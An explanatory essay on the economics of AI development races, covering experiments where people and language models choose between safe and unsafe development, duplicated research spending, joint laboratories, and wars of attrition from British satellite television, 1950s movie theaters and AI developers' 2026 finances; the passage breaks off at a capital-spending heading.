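In these experiments, players pay money for speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, players instead gain speed by taking risks. Two players each run a company and, in every round, choose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development.

A safe move takes the company one step forward and an unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. In each round, the two companies also split 4 points in proportion to the steps they took, and a company that chose the safe move loses 1 point. If one company plays safe and the other doesn't, the safe one therefore gets 0.6 points and the unsafe one gets 2.4.

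From the fifth round on, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

The winner also risks losing everything it has earned, including the prize. The risk equals a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner that chose the unsafe move in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of ending with nothing. The loser always keeps its points from the individual rounds.

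The experiment used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table shows what a player could expect if both players made the same kind of move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a maximum of 10 percent, constant racing is slightly better for both players than constant safety, so it isn't wasteful for them. With the higher maximums, constant racing makes both lose more than half of what they could have had. If these were the only two strategies, the higher maximums would make the race an assurance game, because a player whose rival was always safe would do best to be safe too.

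But a player can also make just one unsafe move. In a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, that is enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, this player has only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and so expects about 99 points instead of 59. Constant safety is therefore never an equilibrium when players can mix safe and unsafe moves.

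Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. When the maximum was 90 percent, a winner who chose it that often would have about an even chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later, and people took more risks in it. However, 69 percent of the players in that group were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

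The opponent's previous choice mattered more. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. A player's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe choices.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler analyses, a player's position had no clear effect. In a more detailed one, players who were ahead took fewer risks, but mainly when both sides had just chosen the safe option. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the data did not support their planned hypotheses, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

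Even so, the experiment shows that incentives alone can produce a race. The players had no shareholders or national rivalry and did not believe they were building a world-changing technology, yet most of their moves were unsafe, even when both would have earned far more by playing safe.

The experiment can't show how often company boards would do the same with billions of dollars at stake. Boards have months to deliberate, have reputations to protect and continue to deal with their rivals after the race. Those differences could make them more careful, but a larger prize could make them race harder. The game also leaves out the shared hazard, since a player's unsafe moves put only that player's earnings at risk.

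### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game against copies of themselves and compared their choices with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

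The models also reacted differently to danger. The next table shows the share of unsafe moves for people and for five of the models. The figures for people start with the second round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
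| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was even more extreme, choosing the unsafe option almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. People as a group hardly reacted to the difference between 60 and 90 percent, but some individuals were unsafe in nearly every round and others were almost always safe.

Pham and colleagues used a computer to group players' games by their first five rounds, and it found eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Copies of a single model are therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of people, even when their average is similar. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but its opponent's last move was little help in predicting its next one, whereas for people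 it was the best predictor.

A model's behavior also depended heavily on its instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let a model make such decisions, the wording of the instructions might matter more than the choice of model.

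With more than two companies, each round's points still depend on the companies' shares of the total steps, and all companies tied for the lead split the final prize. Pham and colleagues tested two models in 180 such races:

| Model | Unsafe moves with 3 companies | With 4 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rival companies grew. This is weak evidence about the effect of competition, because adding companies also changed the points at stake and the length of the instructions.

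It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but their choices alone don't show that they calculated the consequences.

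### Whether talking and agreements reduce the waste

Players in these AI races could not talk to each other or make binding promises. Domingos and Han suggest testing races that include commitments, monitoring or coordinated slowdowns. Other researchers have already tried several ways of letting rivals cooperate in ordinary contests.

Communication has a large effect on spending. Sheremeta reports that when Cason and colleagues let two rivals or rival groups talk with each other, the two sides usually agreed to spend close to nothing, which is the best result for the players.

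*Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* describes an experiment in which giving each group a leader tended to raise spending, except when the leaders of rival groups could communicate.

Payments can also prevent a contest. Kimbrough and Sheremeta let one player offer the other money to avoid competing, and players learned to avoid the contest even when no contract enforced the deal. In related experiments, rivals could toss a coin instead of competing, the remedy that Maynard Smith proposed for wars of attrition. They often did so, including when one side was stronger and when the result wasn't binding. They cooperated more than a one-off prisoner's dilemma would predict, since the loser of a non-binding toss could still fight. With small stakes, though, players give up little by keeping their word.

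Playing against the same rival repeatedly is a less reliable way to reduce overspending. Across the 30 contest experiments, Sheremeta found no clear difference in overspending between players who kept the same opponents and players who changed them. But repeated play did help in an experiment by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, in which players divided their effort between producing wealth and fighting over it. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often only after heavy early conflict, and this considerably reduced the average effort spent on fighting. Players had to take costly steps to signal that they wanted peace.

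## Measurements of duplicated research

Outside laboratory experiments, economists can rarely tell which companies' research projects duplicate each other, so they estimate the waste indirectly from what happens to one company when others do more research. Most of this evidence comes from industries other than AI.

### Separating spillovers from business stealing

A company's research can help other firms, which learn from it, and hurt them by taking their customers. These effects may cancel out, so measuring only their sum could show almost no effect even if both were large. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates them by relying on the fact that firms with similar technology don't always compete. For example, a maker of medical scanners and a maker of phone cameras might patent similar image-processing methods but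 never compete for customers. An electric-car company and a gasoline-car company want the same buyers but use different technology.

The method gives each pair of firms two scores between 0 and 1. Technical closeness compares how their patents divide among 426 technology classes, and market closeness compares how their sales divide among industries. If T_ik is the share of firm i's patents that fall in class k, the technical closeness of firms i and j is

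Σ T_ik · T_jk / √(Σ T_ik² · Σ T_jk²)

where the sums run over all the classes. Suppose one firm has half its patents in chip design and half in software, and another has all of its patents in software. Their score is 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71. If the second firm has built up $10 billion of research, it adds $7.1 billion to the pool of research that the first might learn from. If the two sell in different industries, it adds nothing to the pool of research by the first firm's competitors. The economists then check how a firm's stock-market value, patents and productivity change as each pool grows.

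Both effects appeared in the data on American firms, but spillovers were larger. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research brings society at least twice the return that it brings the firm paying for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), with nearly three times as many firms and data up to 2015. They estimated that additional research returned 13.6 percent to the firm and 57.7 percent to society, about four times as much, up from about three times earlier.

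The newer data also show more signs of rivalry. A firm tends to patent less when its competitors do more research, which the original study did not find. When competitors' research grows by 10 percent, a firm's own research rises by about 5.4 percent relative to its sales. Rivals in a contest might behave this way, but so might firms that notice the same new opportunity.

The same problem could exaggerate the spillovers, since good news about a technology raises both the research and the value of every firm that uses it. The economists therefore looked at changes in research caused by tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons mostly unrelated to new opportunities. In the 2018 study, this cut the estimated benefit of spillovers to a firm's market value by two thirds but hardly changed the estimated damage from competitors' research. The estimate of business stealing thus seems more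 reliable than the estimate of spillovers.

Economists can't simply apply the method to frontier developers. It needs some firms that share technology without sharing customers, and frontier developers share both.

### Stepping on toes

These returns don't say how much of the research is duplicated. To represent duplication, economists use a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. In models of economic growth developed by Charles Jones and John Williams, the number of new ideas that a given stock of knowledge yields each year is proportional to

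R^λ

where R is the amount of research. If λ is 1, twice as much research produces twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, it produces only 41 percent more. Differentiating shows that an additional project adds λ times as much as the average project produces. With a λ of 0.5, half of what a new project seems to contribute would have come from other projects anyway. In the earlier example of five firms attempting the same invention, the fifth attempt added 43 percent as much as the average attempt was worth.

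Even heavy duplication doesn't prove that there is too much research. Suppose an average project yields knowledge worth $100 million to society and $30 million to the company that pays for it. Companies will start any new project that costs less than $30 million. If λ is 0.5, a new project adds $50 million of knowledge, which is more than it costs, so society would gain from more projects than companies are willing to fund. In this simple case, companies do too much research only if they capture a share of the value larger than λ.

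Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring The Social Return To R&D*, conservatively estimated that optimal research spending is at least two to four times actual spending. Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, used a fuller model in which new products also destroy the profits of old ones, and found that an economy typically does too little research. The only exceptions required both extremely strong duplication and a very high interest rate. They reached this result by fitting a model to data on growth, research and prices, not by counting repeated projects.

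Rivals take business from one another, yet total research still appears too low for society. Both can be true because a firm's research takes sales from its competitors, while much of the knowledge it produces benefits firms in other industries. An agreement among competitors to do less research could therefore raise all their profits while making everyone else poorer.

These averages can't be applied directly to AI, because an economy can do too little research overall and still have too many entrants in one race. The estimates also leave out any dangers the research creates for everyone. If faster AI research raises the risk of a disaster, its return to society is lower than its spillovers alone would suggest, and could be negative.

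### A race to map proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores the quality of each structure by objective measures. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy describes it as an unusually good record of both effort and quality.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies how racing affects research on protein structures. In its model, a scientist who works longer on a structure gets a better result but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising proteins attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush their work on those proteins the most.

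The data matched this prediction. Proteins that looked more promising beforehand drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein also compared scientists who were racing to publish with others whose jobs gave them less reason to care about being first. The relationships were weaker in the second group, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible. If promising proteins were simply harder to map well, both groups should have done worse on them to a similar degree.

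Haste is wasteful here because somebody has to improve the poor structures later. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of doing so at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion for all the work since the archive opened in 1971. The races may still have done more good than harm, since other scientists also received the structures sooner.

Teams that lose a race usually still publish their work. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. Contest theory predicts less racing when the runner-up also gets a reward, but the remaining advantage of being first was evidently enough to make people in this field hurry.

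### Where AI developers' computing power goes

Direct measurements of duplication among AI developers are scarce, partly because developers keep most experiments private. The best available indirect evidence is how they divide their computing power. Before the final training run that produces a released model, a developer tests ideas on a smaller scale, generates training data and builds models it never releases. A rival that knew the results could skip much of this work.

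*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
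| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI did not publish its figure, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated it from press reports of OpenAI's computing costs and its own estimates of what the released models cost to train. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, and falls to about 12 percent if its Hailuo video models are excluded. The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the split in computation may be less lopsided.

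About $4.5 billion of OpenAI's $5 billion went to work other than final training runs. A second developer of the same size could waste at most that much by repeating OpenAI's exploration. The actual waste could be lower, because the second developer might test different ideas or need to find out whether a known idea works with its own models.

If companies behind the frontier could freely learn what works, they should spend relatively less on experiments. MiniMax fits this idea because it used a larger share of its research computing for final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent more than three quarters of their research computing on work other than final runs, so whatever they learned from others had not made experiments unnecessary.

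More recent disclosures divide computing power differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocated its computing power. About 6 percent of the computing power for research and development went to safety and about 12 percent to research driven by AI during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither number measures how much of the work overlapped with a rival's.

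### How quickly rivals catch up

A rival often needs only months to match a new method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of o1, the first "reasoning" model, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Within months of its release in 2024, several developers had produced reasoning models, some with several times less computing power. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is estimated to have used about a tenth as much for DeepSeek-R1 as OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

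Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* likewise concluded that models that run on a personal computer would probably make frontier abilities widely available in less than a year.

Fast imitation is evidence of both duplication and spillovers. Several teams worked on a problem that OpenAI had already solved, but knowing that a solution existed helped them decide where to look. If followers can match a result with a tenth of the computing power, repeating it wastes much less than the leader spent. DeepSeek also released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, so other developers could build on it without training a similar model from scratch.

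If a developer's lead lasts less than a year, it must earn back its research costs in that time or find a new advantage. Short leads can therefore reduce the reward for any one discovery while forcing developers to keep paying for the next.

### Two cases of parallel discovery

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their researchers, while testing models they had not yet released, had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. The companies informed the US government and withheld their techniques and the exact dates.

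It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, the second effort gave defenders new information. If they found the same ones, it provided useful confirmation, particularly since outsiders cannot examine the methods, and suggested that other capable developers, including hostile ones, might find them too. That is a good reason to replace the affected systems quickly. Both companies say they test models for such abilities before release, and each would need to do so regardless of what the other found. Little of this work looks like waste, though outsiders cannot tell how much it cost.

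The second case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A famous problem is whether their solutions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were also working on the problem with AI, and on November 20 they released a proof that needs no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed their proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

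The November proof is a stronger result, so the second team did more than repeat the first. But the two efforts may not have been independent. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reported that Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, news of one team's approach helped another finish first, so the case involved a spillover as well as a race.

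Two well-known successes are a poor sample for judging duplication in general, because most of the repetition may be in failed experiments. Companies announce important discoveries but seldom disclose that they spent a month on an experiment that had already failed at a rival company.

### Secrecy, publication and open weights

Secrecy causes duplication because developers can't avoid repeating experiments they don't know about. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If the information would speed up rivals, they must be spending time or money to discover it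 themselves. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to measure the duplication.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a history of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the same data for his company. Kaplan (2026) remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share such information. A rival can learn from such a curve what level of performance is possible, but not how to reach it, so publishing the curve probably prevents less duplication than describing the methods would.

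When a developer publishes a method, its rivals can skip the exploratory research, which costs more than training, but each must still train its own model. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run. Open weights can also remove the cost of training, since other developers can start from the finished model.

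Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers or talk to friends at other companies. Leaders benefit too, because they hire from smaller laboratories and read published research. Followers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method often called distillation. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. The follower would still have to do much of the later trial-and-error training itself.

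All these channels reduce repeated work, but they also reduce what a developer earns from being first. Immediate publication, which ends the contest in Gan's model, could therefore leave developers unwilling to pay for useful research.

### Pooling the research

Developers could avoid this difficulty by paying for research together, in a joint laboratory or a consortium whose members all receive the results. They would agree on the costs in advance, so no member could wait for the others to pay.

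The possible savings are large, but their size is unknown. Suppose three developers each spend $5 billion on computing for research, with $4.5 billion of it going to exploration, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024. If all their exploration were identical, doing it once would save $9 billion of the $15 billion. If only a fifth of it overlapped, the saving would be $1.8 billion.

The main danger of a joint laboratory is that it might pursue only one approach. In the earlier example of independent attempts at a $100 billion invention, a laboratory that made one attempt would be worth less to society than three competing firms, but more than five. If it made two attempts, it would be worth more than either group.

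The atomic bomb program showed that a joint laboratory can pursue more than one method. Separate companies may all follow the same approach, and if they already do, pooling their research would reduce diversity only a little. Companies adopted reasoning models quickly, which suggests that they converge once someone has shown what works, but their search for the next method may be more varied.

Consortium members might also do less research than is best for society. If the invention were worth $300 billion to the public but still only $100 billion to the firms, a consortium of five firms would make two attempts instead of five. Its members would gain $12.8 billion, but society as a whole would lose about $52 billion.

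A narrower pool could cover the routine experiments that every developer runs, and leave each free to pursue its own new ideas. Developers could also pool safety research, because they all gain if a rival's system is less likely to cause a shared disaster. But pooling it would save little money if others spend as small a share on safety as Anthropic did in July. To save more, companies would have to share the work that makes their models more capable, and the developer with the best private methods would have the most to lose by joining.

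## Histories of firms that tried to outlast each other

Companies that would never share their research sometimes merge after years of losses. Sky Television and British Satellite Broadcasting did so in 1990, and their fight is unusually well documented. American movie theaters in the 1950s provide more cases, since hundreds of towns had several struggling theaters whose owners could each wait for the others to close.

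### British satellite television

At the end of 1986, Britain's broadcasting regulator chose British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB), a company owned by large media groups, to run the country's official satellite channels. BSB had to use a new transmission system and follow public-service rules, and its owners expected some protection from competition in return. But Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television avoided those obligations by renting space on a satellite based in Luxembourg. Sky began broadcasting in February 1989, while equipment problems delayed BSB until spring 1990.

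By then Sky was losing an estimated $5 million a week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British Rivals Fight 'Star Wars'*, and Murdoch was prepared to sustain losses for five years. BSB's backers were also ready to pay. Holden's (1998) thesis on British satellite policy describes a January 1990 refinancing in which a bank offered £450 million if the shareholders matched it. By autumn the two companies were together losing about £11 million a week. BSB lost more than £1 billion in all, according to *Simonds-Gooding's Brief Orbit* (Kruger, 1991).

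A New York broker, John Veronis, thought this ridiculous. In July 1990 he invited Murdoch and the chairman of Reed, one of BSB's main owners, to dinner to discuss a merger, but nothing came of it. By October, Murdoch's News Corporation owed more than A$10 billion and could not repay most of an A$750 million loan, and its shares had lost over half their value. BSB was struggling to raise its next round of money. The two sides agreed on a merger within weeks. Holden writes that Murdoch was still thinking of pulling out the day before the announcement, but his banks insisted on the deal.

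In November 1990, Sky and BSB merged to form British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB), with each side owning half. BSB's shareholders put in £70 million and Sky £30 million, and a BSB loan was to supply another £100 million. Sky would receive 80 percent of the first £400 million of profit. The two sides would then share profits equally for twelve years, after which BSB's shareholders would receive 80 percent of the next £400 million. Both sides would get the same extra amount from the uneven splits, but Sky would receive its extra money first. At an interest rate of 10 percent, and with twelve years between the two payments, the arrangement would be worth about £80 million more to Sky than equal shares throughout.

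### Why the merger came so late

BSB's chief executive, Anthony Simonds-Gooding, told Kruger that there was never an obvious moment to stop. He ridiculed the idea that BSB and Sky could have merged in early 1989, asking "What would we have merged?" In the middle of that year Sky was doing badly, and BSB's owners thought they could still win. Sky recovered after Murdoch started selling dishes directly to households in September. It was clear only around January 1990 that BSB had a serious competitor, and by then its launch was weeks away.

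On this account, BSB's owners acted like rational players in a war of attrition, comparing the costs still ahead at each stage with their chances of winning. However, Simonds-Gooding had a reputation to defend, and the executive who ran Sky at its launch called it "a mystery" that BSB's shareholders kept paying for so long.

The outcome fits less well with the idea that the side with less money gives way. Holden thinks Sky might well have collapsed first if the merger had not happened when it did. Yet Sky's managers took over, and almost all of BSB's senior managers were gone within weeks. Frank Barlow, who ran the BSB shareholder Pearson, told Kruger that both companies would have gone out of business without the merger, and that Sky got the top job because it was ahead at the time.

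A company loses less by giving up if it can merge with its rival, but the prospect of a merger also gives each company a reason to keep spending, because the one with more customers can demand better terms.

### Who paid for the fight

A year after the merger, BSkyB was losing about £1.5 million a week, according to The Media Leader's *BSkyB*. If the two companies had agreed at the July dinner and saved £9.5 million a week from then on, they would have been about £150 million better off by November. That estimate is generous because the savings took time and some of the later improvement came from new subscribers.

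Part of the two companies' loss was a transfer to Hollywood studios. BSB and Sky had bid against each other for films, with BSB alone committing a reported $700 million. The merged company renegotiated those deals at much lower prices, so the studios lost what the broadcasters saved. Other spending was wasted. BSB had paid $300 million for two satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Satellite Firm's Operations Hit a Snag* (1990), but the merged company switched to the one Sky was renting. An analyst estimated in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Company in U.K. Faces Hurdles* (1991) that replacing BSB's incompatible dishes would cost up to $76 million more.

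Viewers no longer had to guess which dish would become useless, but they had five channels to choose from instead of nine, and within a year BSkyB was raising the price of its movie channels. "Of course monopolies are always cheaper than competition," wrote Michael Grade, who ran a rival broadcaster. The government chose not to ask the competition authorities to investigate. BSkyB still had debts of more than £1.3 billion in late 1991 and did not expect significant profits before 1994.

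The rivalry between the American satellite radio companies XM and Sirius ended similarly, with an agreement to merge in 2007. McGrath (2007), in *XM and Sirius to merge*, calls it a war of attrition and compares it to the rivalry between BSB and Sky. But people remember such fights because they were spectacular, so they are a poor guide to how much money rivals usually lose by waiting.

### Movie theaters that stayed open too long

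Takahashi avoided this problem by studying theaters across the United States from 1949 to 1955, when television was taking their audience. He used yearbooks that listed every theater, and treated each county with ten or fewer as a separate market. Almost all theaters had a single screen, so an owner could not shrink the business and had to bear the losses or close.

The yearbooks show roughly when each theater closed, but Takahashi had to estimate when it would have closed if no owner had been waiting for a rival to leave. The number of theaters that each county supported before the decline indicates how much competitors reduced one another's profits. Closures in counties with a single theater show how quickly television reduced demand, because those owners had no rival to outlast. Takahashi uses these two results to predict when theaters in other counties would have closed without waiting,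 and attributes the remaining delay to waiting. The share of closures in the first three years helps separate the effect of waiting from the other effects.

He compared actual closures with two imaginary cases. In one, a regulator closes theaters at the times that maximize their combined profit. In the other, owners decide for themselves but know one another's costs, so each theater closes as soon as it would start to lose money. Closures come later in the second case than in the first because theaters stay open while they are still profitable. Any further delay in the actual closures comes from owners who accepted losses in the hope that a rival would leave.

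| Average delay in closing | All counties | Counties with two theaters |
|---|---|---|
| Theaters still making a profit | 2.58 years | 2.22 years |
| Theaters losing money and hoping to outlast a rival | 0.10 years | 0.15 years |
| The same, if demand had stayed constant | 1.06 years | 1.84 years |

(The first two rows cover only counties where some closure came late.)

The total delay averaged about 2.7 years, the same figure as in Takahashi's 2015 published version. Most of the delay came from business stealing, and only about five weeks of it came from a war of attrition in the strict sense. Suppose a theater earns $3,000 a year, and its rival would earn $5,000 more if that theater closed. Closing it would raise their combined earnings by $2,000 a year, but its owner has no reason to close it.

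Delay cost the theaters less than the length of the wait suggests. In the median county, the best possible timing would have raised their combined profits by 4.9 percent, and only 0.2 percentage points of that came from loss-making theaters trying to outlast each other. This calculation leaves out moviegoers, who would have lost some local theaters two or three years earlier with the best timing.

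The five-week figure depends heavily on the model, because the yearbooks record closures only to the nearest year. The model also fits unevenly, predicting the exact number of closures in 83 percent of counties with one theater, 59 percent of those with two or three, and 23 percent of those with more than five.

Theater owners gave up quickly because falling demand reduced what they could gain by outlasting a rival. If demand had been constant, owners in two-theater counties would have waited twelve times as long, and Takahashi suggests that contests over new technologies are closer to the constant-demand case. Demand for AI is growing, so rivals may wait even longer, unless the market becomes large enough for all of them.

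### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, but its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. This loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in company stock, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 notes in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion.

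Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had a quarterly operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI was losing about 24 times as much and expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the year.

The war of attrition model predicts that rivals will coexist for a long time at a loss, and OpenAI's accounts look like that. Anthropic fits the model less well, because it loses half a billion dollars a quarter and may soon break even, which gives it little reason to leave whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI's investors are more likely paying for growth or a lead in technology, since funding its losses mainly in the hope that Anthropic would give up would be a poor bet.

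OpenAI's sales nearly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The company lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. These figures imply that revenue grew by 49 percent between the two quarters, while costs, excluding stock pay, grew by 24 percent. If both rates continued, revenue would catch up with costs in little more than a year. Neither rate is likely to last that long, and OpenAI's cash spending sped up in the second half of 2026. Investors also have reason to be wary of forecasts, because in October the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

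OpenAI has also cut prices on its latest models to attract business customers. Price cuts can be part of a war of attrition, since they increase the losses of everyone who has to match them. They can equally be ordinary competition between companies whose costs are falling. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI's prices cover the cost of answering customers' requests.

Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. This would give them more money to continue, but they would also have to publish detailed accounts, and a weak company would lose the advantage that Myatt finds in being hard for rivals to assess. Google and Meta depend less on investors' patience because they can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, much as Murdoch's newspapers and film studio supported Sky until the debts came due.

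### Developers that have stopped

Some companies have already given up building large general models, usually without closing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to services for businesses. Google rehired the founders of Character.AI that August, and the company said it would make more use of other developers' models. Both companies had far less money than the leaders, as the war-of-attrition model predicts. Both still received money when they gave up, because Microsoft and Google paid to license their technology.

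ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites one recruiter who told the outlet Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training, the first stage of training. He places senior AI staff and so has a good view of who is hiring, but his figure is an impression, not a count. The article adds that people leaving the big companies to found their own have mostly chosen products such as AI agents over general models.

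These departures resemble the early exits of surplus firms in Klemperer and Bulow's model. But a dozen companies in one country is still a large number if the market has room for only two or three. Money also does not reliably predict who has stayed. The same recruiter says that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both much smaller than Alibaba or Tencent, have kept their staff better than those two companies.

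Chinese developers have meanwhile won users. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks 'Massive Capital Destruction' as China Gains Edge* (2026) quotes figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. In one week of July 2026, leading Chinese models processed 36.4 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) on OpenRouter, eight times as many as in late April, while the top American models processed 7.4 trillion. The figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market. They still show how quickly a newcomer can gain ground, whereas in a simple war of attrition the number of rivals can only fall.

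### Who would survive a bust

BSkyB's owners could hope to recover their losses because nobody was left to compete with them. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, fears a similar ending for AI. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that a crash like those that hit the railroads could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A developer that depends on investors cannot continue once they stop paying, while a company with other profits can buy the developer's computers and hire its researchers cheaply. The prospect of such a crash would also give rich companies more reason to hold out now.

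In the report that Open Magazine describes, analysts at the brokerage Jefferies predict almost the opposite, with "massive capital destruction in the US" as customers move to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. In that case a company could outlast every American rival and still earn little. Suppose an open model does a job for $1, and customers would pay 30 cents more for the better answers of the last surviving developer. That developer can charge at most $1.30, even as a monopolist. BSkyB had no such limit, because its viewers could not download its film channels for free and would have had to buy a new dish to switch services.

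Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public, so this limit on prices would survive a crash. It would weaken over time unless somebody kept training new open models, and a crash might bankrupt the companies that do. Customers would also still need computers to run the open models, so the largest firms could take over their rivals' data centers and earn money by renting them out, even if they made little profit from selling their own models.

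## Capital spending records and the risk of excess capacity

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment from July to September 2026, much of it for AI. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). If demand falls short, these companies will have a capital overhang, meaning more buildings and equipment than they would then choose to own. Each may build too much because the others are building, even if they would all earn more by building less.

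### The spending record

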